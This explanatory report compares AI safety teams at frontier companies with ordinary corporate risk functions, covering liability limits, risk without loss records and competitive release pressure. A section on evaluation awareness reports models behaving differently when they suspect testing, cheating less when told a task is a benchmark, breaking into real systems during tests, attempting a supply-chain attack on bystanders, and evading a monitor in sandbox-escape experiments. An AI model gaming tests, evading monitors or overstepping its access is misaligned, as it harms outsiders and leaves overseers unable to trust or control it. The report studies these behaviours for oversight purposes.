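# AI safety work inside companies compared with ordinary corporate risk functions

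## What legal, procurement, IT and AI safety staff do in a company

Large companies employ several kinds of staff to manage risk. Lawyers warn of lawsuits, compliance officers check that staff obey the rules, procurement staff vet suppliers, IT security staff decide who may open which system, and enterprise risk managers try to track risks across the whole company. Companies that develop artificial intelligence have these ordinary risk functions too. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), also employ safety teams that research, test for or guard against severe harm from their company's own models. Some of these staff are concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

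People disagree about whether AI safety work is a new kind of work or ordinary corporate risk work applied to a harder subject. If a safety team is another compliance department, a company can draw on decades of experience with such departments to decide where to place the team, how to pay it and how to protect it, but that experience may be a poor guide if the work is something else.

### The ordinary risk functions

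Company lawyers typically give reasoned opinions on whether a plan would break the law, how bad the consequences could be, and what change would make it safer. Somebody else usually then decides what to do. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) classes lawyers who only write opinions as supporting the business, and those who are answerable for compliance as helping to run it.

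The general counsel or chief legal officer heads the legal department and ranks near the top of the company. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey Key Findings* (2026) covers 1,049 participants in 43 countries. It reports that 84% of these officers report to the chief executive and 79% almost always attend board meetings. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *New Survey Informs Board Oversight of Chief Legal Officers* (2026), Michael Peregrine, a retired law-firm partner, points to less reassuring results from the same survey. Only a little over half of the officers also report directly to the board, and 42% of those who do not report to the chief executive report to the finance chief. Peregrine thinks this second finding is potentially disturbing, since the finance chief has to control budgets and complying with the law costs money. The survey also gives some indication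 of what these lawyers worry about, with a fifth citing barriers to the company's growth and expansion and 4% citing litigation.

The Society for Corporate Governance's *Chief Legal Officer General Counsel Benchmarking* (2026) reports that 64% of top legal officers oversee compliance, 41% ethics, 40% privacy and 35% risk. Legal and compliance are still distinct jobs. Roughly, lawyers work out what the law requires, and compliance officers check whether the company complies.

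Banks define the compliance department's job more fully than most businesses do, because their supervisors expect it. In *Compliance functions* (2026), the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, says the department should write guidance, train staff, check new products for legal problems before the bank sells them, test whether employees follow procedures, and report breaches upward along with the remedy. Its output is therefore test results, findings and sometimes objections to new products. The Committee also wants the head of compliance to run no business line and to have direct access to the board. Compliance officers should not earn more when the business they monitor does well, and when the head of compliance leaves, the bank should tell its supervisor why. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, guidance for American prosecutors similarly directs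 them, when they judge a company's compliance programme, to ask whether compliance staff have enough seniority, resources and autonomy from management.

Procurement staff buy goods and services, and they belong among the risk functions because much of a company's trouble comes from its suppliers. CIPS's *What is procurement?*, an introduction from the buyers' professional body, lists among their tasks vetting suppliers before purchase and drafting contracts that protect the buyer. This work produces vendor approvals and contract terms. Suppose a bank wants an outside firm to run its payroll. Under the sequence in the Basel Committee's *Third-party risks* (2026), the bank's staff first assess the risk of outsourcing payroll at all, then investigate the firm, negotiate the contract and monitor the firm's performance. They also have a plan for ending the arrangement. Approval might depend on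 an outside audit of the firm's security, and a contract term might require the firm to report a data leak within a day.

Procurement seems to have no standard place in the reporting structure. SAP's *Procurement's new AI ambitions* cites a 2025 SAP-sponsored survey of executives in which 46% said that procurement reported to the chief operating officer and 23% to the finance chief. In McKinsey's *Transforming procurement functions for an AI-driven world*, two-thirds of respondents say they report to the chief executive or the finance chief. CAPS Research's *SM leaders reporting Directly to CEO* puts the share of supply management leaders reporting to the chief executive at 18% in 2025, up from 10% in 2017. The surveys drew on different samples, and practice differs by sector, so the figures are better evidence that reporting lines vary than of how common each one is.

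IT security staff write access rules. For example, a clerk in accounts may read payment records but not alter them, and an engineer who changes teams loses access to the old team's servers. Security staff and their colleagues in IT policy also decide which software employees may install. A manager can go ahead against a legal opinion, but an employee without permission to open a file cannot open it unless someone with the power to grant exceptions grants one. Yet the people who write these rules often rank below the lawyers. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) describes a survey of 662 chief information security officers. Of these, 64% report to the head of IT or someone else in IT leadership, whose systems they police, and 36% report to business leaders such as the chief executive or general counsel. More than half said their job had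 outgrown what they could fully manage.

Enterprise risk management collects what the other functions know about risks. It usually produces a risk register, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and severe each problem is estimated to be, and who has to deal with it. A chief risk officer often leads the work and, in banks especially, may report to the board as well as to the chief executive.

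### The three lines model

When so many people watch for risk, each can assume that someone else is handling a given danger. The standard remedy is the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who run the business, those who oversee its risks, and internal auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the current version in 2020, revising the older "three lines of defence", a name many bankers still use.

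Suppose, for example, that a bank's mortgage department wants to start lending to self-employed people whose income is hard to verify. The department is the first line. It makes the loans, earns the profit and is responsible for the risk that borrowers will not repay. Risk managers and compliance officers outside the department form the second line. The risk managers estimate what the bank would lose in a recession and compare that figure with the limit the board has accepted, while the compliance officers check whether sales staff treat applicants fairly. Both groups can object and take their objections to senior management. Internal auditors, the third line, examine the loan files to see whether the department verified incomes as it promised and, if it did not, whether the second line noticed. The auditors report to the board and took no part in designing the loans or the checks.

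The Basel Committee and the IIA disagree about how independent the second line is. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) groups risk management and compliance with internal audit as control functions, all with a responsibility independent from management. The IIA holds that second-line staff share in management's decisions and are therefore "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A company can give its chief risk officer some independence through a direct line to the board, but risk management remains part of management's job. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model* describes internal audit as "qualitatively different", because nobody can be responsible for something and also give an independent opinion of it.

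The IIA has an interest in saying this because it is the auditors' own association, but its logic is sound. Compliance and audit are already different kinds of risk work in an ordinary company, and hiring more compliance officers does not produce auditors. Independence, which protects the people who judge a risk from those who gain by taking it, may likewise be a difference in kind between AI safety work and ordinary risk functions, though auditors had it before AI companies did.

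The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, of whom 75% said their organisation followed it. In 2022, he also found no sign that the big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted it. The model is useful here for showing where a given job sits and who can overrule the person doing it.

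### Three jobs called AI safety

"AI safety" can refer to any of three jobs, and much of the disagreement about whether safety staff resemble compliance officers arises because people have different jobs in mind.

The most widespread kind of AI safety work is governing the AI that an organisation buys. When a bank, a hospital or a school district uses a model that another organisation trained, its staff have to decide on what terms. In a typical case, a supplier offers a bank an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to handle customers' requests. The bank's AI governance officer must decide whether the agent may only read customers' accounts or also change them, and which actions need a human's approval. The EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as one for scoring loan applicants, to arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system and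 keep logs, even if it never works on the model's internals.

*The Factory Gate Fallacy*, a 2026 forum essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, defends this first job against the belief that safety work ends with the model's developer. The author compares it with cybersecurity, which companies once left to software makers but which even very small firms now handle themselves. The comparison seems right for this job. The author concedes, though, that a security team that is excellent at protecting passwords is not necessarily equipped to judge whether a medical triage model disadvantages some patients. Companies can hire people with that skill, and many have begun to. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that 77% of organisations are working on AI governance of some kind.

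Responsible AI teams, which some companies call AI ethics teams, do the second job. They work on fairness, transparency and social harm in the company's own AI products. For example, before a software company releases a tool that screens job applications, the responsible AI team measures whether it rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and recommends how large a gap the company should tolerate. The team needs statistics to measure the gap and moral judgement to decide how much of it is tolerable. Schuett gives setting such fairness thresholds as an example of a task for which product builders may lack the expertise. The people at risk are the applicants, who are outside the company. Discrimination law already protects them in many places, so the company's lawyers also have reason to care about the result, and the two departments can end up working on the same case.

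The third job is safety work at a frontier AI company. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and to find out whether it really does so or only appears to while they are watching. Other staff build safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Others test for dangerous capabilities. Typically, before the company releases a new model, these specialists spend days or weeks trying to get it to help with tasks such as making a biological weapon. They compare the help they get with what a novice could find without the model, and report whether the result crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework, its published rules for such findings.

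Schuett describes an early and milder case of such testing, in which OpenAI asked outside experts to identify ways people could misuse its image generator DALL·E 2 before its release. Much of the rest of this work needs access that only the developer has. *The Factory Gate Fallacy*, which argues for spreading safety staff widely, grants that studying a model's inner workings depends on the model's internals and on saved copies from its training, most of which stay inside the labs. Few people do this third job. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that those focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

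A frontier company also buys software and sells products, so it needs all three jobs, and some of its work belongs to two categories at once. Guarding a model's weights (the file of numbers a thief would copy to steal the model) uses IT security methods such as access rules, logs and locked rooms. It may also serve the safety team's purpose of keeping a dangerous capability away from people who would use it. Staff do not always see their roles as an outsider would. Schuett observed in 2022 that technical safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management.

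### A test for a difference in kind

In this report, a difference between AI safety work and an ordinary risk function counts as a difference in kind if it would remain after the company gave the ordinary function more staff, skill and authority. Any other difference is one of degree, however large. Some obvious differences, such as specialist knowledge, are weak evidence of a difference in kind. Safety researchers know more about neural networks than lawyers do, but tax lawyers also know more about tax than employment lawyers do, and nobody concludes that tax law is a different kind of activity.

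Some differences between AI safety work and ordinary corporate risk functions are differences of degree, which more expertise, access and authority would remove. If a compliance department cannot tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon, the company can close that gap by hiring biologists, giving them access to the model and letting them delay a launch. Other differences are in purpose, and more resources would not remove them. A procurement team's task is to protect the company from its suppliers. Ten times as many buyers, all excellent and all with a veto, would do that task better but still would not be protecting the public from the company.

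For this test, "authority" must mean the power to obtain information and have decisions obeyed. If it also included the power to choose whom a department protects, no difference between departments could pass the test, because any department could become any other by changing its purpose.

On one view, AI safety staff are like legal, procurement and IT staff, who slow a company down for its own good. A developer whose model helped cause a disaster would face lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its customers, so preventing the disaster is part of managing the company's own risk. Schuett, whose concern is harm to society, notes that the interests of society and the company sometimes coincide in this way. Consistent with this view, he advises the big technology companies to extend the duties of their existing risk teams to cover harm to society, because a separate AI risk team could blur who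 is responsible. Supporters of the view can also argue that companies often change what their risk functions are for, since many legal departments now run privacy and ethics, which they did not always do.

The opposing view is that safety staff do the reverse of ordinary risk work, because they protect outsiders from the company's main product rather than protecting the company. The Basel Committee, by contrast, defines compliance risk as the legal sanctions, financial loss and reputational harm that a bank may suffer from breaking the rules. Under that definition, a customer's loss counts only if it could also harm the bank. A safety team that reasoned in the same way would disregard any harm that the company could survive, and any harm so severe that nobody would be left to sue.

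Banking also offers the best reply to the view that AI safety work differs in kind from ordinary risk work. The Basel Committee's governance guidance ranks shareholders' interests below those of depositors, particularly at retail banks, and its compliance rules cover the fair treatment of customers. A compliance officer who checks how the mortgage department treats applicants is doing an ordinary job, and it already involves protecting outsiders from the bank's main product. Those who see a difference in kind can answer that a supervisor can punish the bank for mistreating applicants, so harm to them also harms the bank. On their account, a safety team would owe outsiders the same protection even if no one could punish the company.

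## How catastrophic AI risk differs from the losses companies usually manage

Courts and regulators can make a company pay for most of the harm it does to outsiders, as long as the company has the money. A bank that overcharges ten thousand borrowers can repay them all and stay in business. People who think AI safety work is different from ordinary risk work usually argue first that AI could cause harms too large for a company to repay. They add that there is no record of such harms to learn from, and that an AI model, unlike a gas pipe, may behave differently during a test. Each claim has some merit, but older industries have faced a version of each.

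### Who bears the loss

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. A paint factory that dumps waste into a river, for example, keeps its profit while fishermen downstream lose their catch. The usual remedy is liability. If the fishermen can sue for everything they lost, their losses become a cost to the factory's owners, who will install a filter whenever it costs less than the damages.

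The remedy fails when the damage exceeds what the factory can pay. Most companies have limited liability, so shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts from their own savings. If the waste does $50 million of damage and the company is worth $20 million, the fishermen can bankrupt it and still be $30 million short. The owners lose no more than they would if the damage were $20 million.

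Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how much such a party spends on care. Spending more on care, x, lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral party with assets y smaller than L can lose at most y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead. Each extra dollar of care saves the party less than it saves society, so the party spends too little. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care at all.

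Such a party may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage just because it could never lose more than its assets.

A hypothetical example shows how wide the gap could be for an AI company. Suppose a frontier AI company worth $1 trillion has a new model ready, but its safety team has found a weakness and wants to delay the release to fix it. The delay would cost the company $10 billion in lost sales, but it would remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $100 trillion of harm, roughly the value of the world's annual output.

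For the world, the expected harm is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which is ten times the cost of the delay, so the company ought to wait. But the company can lose at most its own worth, so its own expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. That is a tenth of the cost of the delay, so a company that considers only its owners' money will release the model. This can happen even if its lawyers and risk managers get every figure right, and better ones would recommend the release with more confidence. Waiting would be in the company's own financial interest only if it were worth more than $10 trillion or the chance of disaster were above 1%.

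A data breach is usually different because the company can afford to pay for the harm. Suppose the same company stores its customers' payment records, and there is a 5% chance that thieves will steal them next year and do the customers $4 billion of harm, a sum the company could pay many times over. The expected harm is $200 million, and a fix costs $50 million. If the courts make the company pay in full, its expected loss is also $200 million, and it buys the fix. If the courts award customers only a tenth of their losses, its expected loss is $20 million, and it does not buy the fix. Legislators can correct that by raising the penalties, but they cannot correct the release decision this way, because no fine can take more from a company than it has.

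Customers can also punish a company themselves by switching to a competitor, for example after losing money in a breach. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces back up the law when a product injures the people who bought it, and when the risks are small. They may not do so if a stranger starts an epidemic with a model's help, because the people who die may never have been the company's customers.

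The figures leave out what executives and shareholders could lose personally. A disaster on this scale could kill them or destroy everything else they own, so few of them would treat the company's share price as the limit of their loss. Still, each would bear only a tiny part of the harm to the world, while a large shareholder's part of the $10 billion is considerable.

A more serious objection is that AI companies have become very rich. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, found little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, which is compatible with the invented example. A $20 billion judgment would hurt a company worth $1 trillion without bankrupting it, so the company and the public have much the same reason to prevent accidents of that size. Their interests diverge only when the harm approaches the company's whole worth. A safety team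 that works on harms of a few billion dollars is therefore doing work quite close to ordinary risk management.

Trout finds other reasons, none specific to AI, why developers may take too little care. Developers may expect the government to rescue them, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Managers who will be in their jobs for only a few years gain little from preventing an accident that might happen once in several decades, and in many industries they resist paying for protection against such accidents.

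Governments can try to restore the missing incentive by making companies hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that both remedies have drawbacks. They may keep some parties with few assets out of worthwhile activities, and insurance weakens the motive to be careful when the insurer cannot see how careful the customer is. For the largest AI risks, nobody sells enough insurance. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and private markets could hardly insure anything much bigger, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure. The hypothetical disaster would cost thousands of times more than that.

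Much of this also applies to nuclear power, which Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) consider the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine in *Catastrophic Liability*. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry. The cap helps victims get compensated quickly but, as Kierans and colleagues note, does not limit the harm itself. Safety engineers at American nuclear plants have therefore spent decades protecting neighbours from losses that their employers would never have to pay in full. Chemical companies whose tanks could poison a city and banks whose failure would damage a whole economy are in a similar position.

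Harms larger than the company that causes them are not new, and governments have found a partial answer to them. They license and inspect nuclear plants rather than leaving safety to the operator's own calculations. An operator that skips a safety check can lose its licence even if no accident follows, which gives it an immediate reason to prevent a remote disaster. Its compliance department then protects the public by protecting the licence. Kierans and colleagues describe the beginnings of something similar for AI. The EU's AI Act puts obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

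How much a safety team's task differs from a compliance department's therefore depends partly on the law. In the invented example, more lawyers would not change the company's calculation, but a licensing authority might. The safety team's distinctive concern is the harm that neither a court nor a regulator can make the company pay for. Strict, well-informed regulation may leave little such harm, though no regulator can punish a company after a disaster that kills everyone.

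*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally those of the organisation. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company following ISO 31000 may deal with a risk by passing it to an insurer or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues count neither as mitigation, because neither makes the harm less likely or less severe. In this respect, a frontier safety team has more in common with designers of safe medical pumps than with enterprise risk managers.

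### Judging a risk without a record of losses

An insurer that covers 100,000 delivery vans knows roughly how many will crash next year, because it knows how many crashed last year. Most ordinary risk functions have similar evidence to work from. Lawyers read statutes and earlier judgments, procurement staff look up how often a supplier has delivered late, and IT security staff keep logs of attempted break-ins. They can also compare last year's estimates with what happened and improve the next ones.

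No AI catastrophe is on record, and one that caused human extinction never could be, because nobody would survive to record it. The lack of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that the risk is small. Suppose each release of a new model carries a 0.1% chance of disaster. After ten releases, there is a 99% chance that nothing has gone wrong, and the company's history would then look the same as if the risk were zero. The company would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster to conclude from its record alone, with the usual 95% confidence, that the risk per release was below 0.1%.

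There is now a short record of lesser incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and later discovered that the search had missed some. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

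Airlines and nuclear operators learn a lot from near misses, and AI companies can too. But four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. They may reflect how that partner set up its tests more than how often models in general will break into systems.

Safety teams use tests and observation in place of claims data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which means deliberately stressing a model to see whether it still behaves well. The results provide only part of the argument needed to reach a conclusion about danger.

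Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of successfully making a biological weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. These figures are invented, and real tests rarely produce such clear results. Even with clear results, the expected harm would also depend on how many people would try and how many would die if one succeeded. If 100 people try each year, the model adds an average of two successful attacks every five years. If only five people try, it adds an average of one every fifty years. A better test of the model would not show which number of attempts is more realistic. An intelligence agency might have better information about that than most AI companies do.

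This helps to explain why safety frameworks usually base their thresholds on a model's capabilities rather than on estimates of harm. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 (which applies ISO 31000 to AI) and ISO 14971 (on medical devices). It found that the frameworks often don't state basic matters, including what counts as a risk, why a threshold is set where it is, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

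A manufacturer of hospital pumps might estimate that a pump will deliver a double dose once in a million uses, assess how badly that would injure a patient, and compare the risk with a limit it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer can add an alarm and estimate the risk again. An AI company that finds its model above a capability threshold will add safeguards, but its framework may give no figure for the risk before or after. Outsiders then have little way to tell whether the company's threshold for hacking represents as much danger as its threshold for biology, let alone how either compares with a competitor's. The standards also require management to give risk work enough resources, which most frameworks address vaguely or not at all.

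The frameworks also have advantages over the standards. They specify in advance which findings trigger which measures, while the standards are often abstract. Ziosi and colleagues note that several frameworks provide for testing by outsiders, which risk management standards rarely do, and that some set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards do not explicitly address. The standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while a frontier company replaces its models many times in that period.

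In the later *Open Problems* paper, Ziosi and colleagues go further, arguing that frontier AI brings "qualitatively novel challenges" as well as larger versions of old ones, and that emerging safety practices may even undermine established risk management. One difficulty arises at the first step of the safety standards, where a manufacturer states the intended use of its product. This is easy for a pump, but a general-purpose model may be used both to write poems and to run a company's accounts, and some of its eventual uses will not have occurred to anyone when the company releases it. Yet the paper also has a category for problems where experts agree on what to do and companies have not done it. More staff and authority would do much to fix these ordinary failures of implementation.

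Insurers also have to judge risks they have hardly ever seen, such as terrorism and nuclear accidents. Trout observes that the insurers who survive have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable risks with 99.5% confidence, so that it should fail no more than once in 200 years. An insurer can meet that requirement and still be unable to survive a disaster that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year. Holding capital also does nothing to prevent a disaster, since it only ensures that the insurer can pay for one.

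Engineering is probably the better comparison. The engineers who assessed early nuclear plants had no history of meltdowns, so they estimated the chance of one by combining known failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts. Ziosi and colleagues mention several attempts to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI, but it is hard to find an equivalent of a pump's failure rate. A safety team would like to know how often a model hides a flaw in its work, or how often a filter stops a determined expert, but the answers can change with every new model. Even so, the difference from other risks seems to be mostly one of degree. Incident records will grow and tests can improve, and a well-staffed compliance department would face the same problem if it had to assess the same risks.

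### Hazards that may respond to the test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being observed, whereas a pump's failure rate does not depend on whether an inspector is in the room. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

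That figure is easy to overinterpret. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and even if it does conclude that, it may behave as it otherwise would. A sensible employee might also wonder whether a very odd request was a test.

There is more direct evidence that the suspicion affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), draws on the report that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. The investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, so they did not have to rely on what it wrote about itself. As cheema reasonably complains, Anthropic hardly estimates in which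 direction the choices changed or by how much.

In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task they could complete by cheating, then added a line to the instructions saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

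An auditor who checks 1,000 expense claims gets a better estimate of how many are false than one who checks 100. If results like this hold up, a safety team that runs an obvious test ten times as often does not get a better estimate of how a model behaves in real use. In the Fable 5.2 experiment, repeating the test would only make the figure of about 7% more precise, although the rate without the warning was nearly five times as high.

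Models can also behave worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they compared across OpenAI's safety tests and similar situations in real use. Stating that the model was being tested made no significant difference, but stating the test's purpose did, and correct and false statements moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was widest in the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Perhaps a model that thinks it is being tested for persistence will ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

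A model may also be less careful in the real world if it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack tampers with something the victims depend on, such as a piece of software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so the belief that everything was simulated can hardly be the whole explanation. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence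 even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

These studies suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the model, the task and what the model takes the test to be about. That makes it much harder to correct for than a bias that always ran in one direction. The problem also extends beyond one company. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness of tests to showing nearly as much as American ones.

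Fraud and IT security departments are the nearest thing to this in an ordinary company. A fraudster who learns that a bank reviews every transfer above $10,000 will send $9,500. Hackers test their programs against antivirus software before using them. Fraud and security staff assume that their opponents study their checks, so they vary the rules, keep some of them secret and pay people to attack without warning. Products have also behaved differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions until it was over, although engineers had written the software to do this.

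AI safety teams have adopted some of these methods. They try to make tests look like everyday work, and they watch what models do in real use. Often one AI agent reads another's actions and written reasoning and raises an alarm if something seems wrong. The news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes an AISI experiment that showed the limits of monitoring. Models tried to break out of a simulated closed environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Where the protections were weakest, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure measures ability more than inclination, because the model refused to try in 64% of runs and AISI was testing a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers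 monitoring useful.

Safety staff may not have a harder job than fraud investigators. They can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence of its instructions and look at its internal activity, none of which an investigator can do to a suspect. But unlike a bank investigating fraudsters, an AI company creates the model it tests. If it trains the model on the results of those tests, the model may only learn to pass them. These are differences in technique, and a security department with the right experts and access could learn to handle them.

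Catching fraud saves a bank money, so the fraud team's manager has good news to report. But when an AI safety team shows that a model behaves well only in tests, it has found a fault in the product that pays everyone's wages, and the company may have to give up a launch.

### When a rival may release anyway

Suppose the company in the invented example now has a rival that is about to release an equally capable model with the same weakness. Whether there is still any point in waiting depends on what the danger is.

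If the danger is that a model might escape its developer's control, each release adds its own risk, so a company that waits removes a 0.1% chance of disaster whatever its rival does. If the danger is that a terrorist gets expert help, one release is enough and a second adds little, so waiting helps only if the rival does not release. The expected benefit of waiting then falls from $100 billion to $10 billion, the same as its cost, if the company puts the chance of a rival release at 90%. Above 90%, even a company that cared as much about the world as about itself would release its model.

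Competition can also raise the company's own cost of waiting. Customers who sign up with the rival during the delay may never come back, so waiting might cost $30 billion instead of $10 billion. Waiting would still reduce the company's expected loss by at most $1 billion.

The rival can do the same calculation, so each company may release because it expects the other to, even if both would prefer that neither did. If each could be sure the other would wait, waiting would again be worth $100 billion to the world. An agreement or a law could give them that assurance, but a safety team inside one company cannot. The company's lawyers might object to an agreement, because competition law restricts arrangements between rivals.

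Kierans and colleagues argue that competition already pushes AI companies to race ahead on capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. Trout describes an "existential" race for market share and two subtler effects. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use much of what it learns. An accident at one company could also ruin the reputation of all of them, as the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. This shared reputation gives companies some reason to monitor each other, but each still bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

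All of this happens outside AI too. Banks relax their lending rules when competitors do, and fishing fleets overfish because each crew expects the others to take whatever it leaves. AI may be unusual in how much can depend on a guess about somebody else's plans. If the chance of a rival release is 70% rather than 90%, waiting is worth $30 billion to the world, three times its original cost. The people best placed to make that guess are often the executives who want to launch, and they have an incentive to guess high.

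## Who AI safety staff are and whom they serve

In the invented example, a company that considers only its owners' money releases the model. Whether anyone inside argues hard for waiting depends on what the safety staff believe, what they stand to gain from a launch and how badly the company needs them. How hard lawyers, compliance officers and IT security staff argue may also depend on these things, but they come to the company by different routes than safety staff do and answer to different people outside it.

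### Training and licences

A company lawyer has usually studied law for years, passed a professional exam and obtained a licence from a bar association or a court. If the lawyer helps an executive destroy evidence, the licensing body can take the licence away, and the lawyer can't practise at any other company either. That gives the lawyer a selfish reason to refuse. Still, the EU's highest court ruled in 2010 that competition investigators may read a company's correspondence with its in-house lawyers, partly because an employee cannot be as independent as a lawyer in an outside firm.

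Compliance officers and IT security staff can earn certificates from professional associations, which can withdraw the certificates for breaches of a code of ethics. Most companies are free to hire people without a certificate, so losing one seldom ends a career. Some countries have stricter rules for banks. A British bank, for example, needs the regulator's approval for the person who oversees compliance.

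Nobody licenses AI safety researchers. Many learn the work outside universities, on programmes such as MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced mentors. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Transformer's main funder also finances much AI safety research. Entry standards can be high, but no professional body can bar a graduate from practising. Much of the field's research also appears on preprint servers and web forums without formal peer review.

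Safety researchers' lack of a licence is a rather shallow difference from professions such as law, because a government could introduce one. It would be harder to write the rules that licensed researchers must follow. A bar association can punish a lawyer for destroying evidence because lawyers broadly agree on what that means. Safety researchers have no comparable agreement on what counts as testing a model properly, or on when they must refuse to approve a release.

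### A cause that came before the job

Unlike most corporate lawyers, many AI safety researchers joined their company because they feared what its product might do to the world. The modern field of AI alignment grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in. AI risk later became a leading cause within effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good.

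Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, sketch a path that they say approximates a real one. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on web forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and keeps reading the same forums in the evenings. Before any company paid them, such a person already thought that AI might end humanity, and they would presumably still think so after leaving.

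The number of safety staff who fit this description is harder to establish. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, reports that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* counts nearly 30 Anthropic employees who registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. This suggests Anthropic has closer ties to the movement than its rivals do. But 30 people are a small part of its workforce, and its chief executive and president have distanced themselves from the movement.

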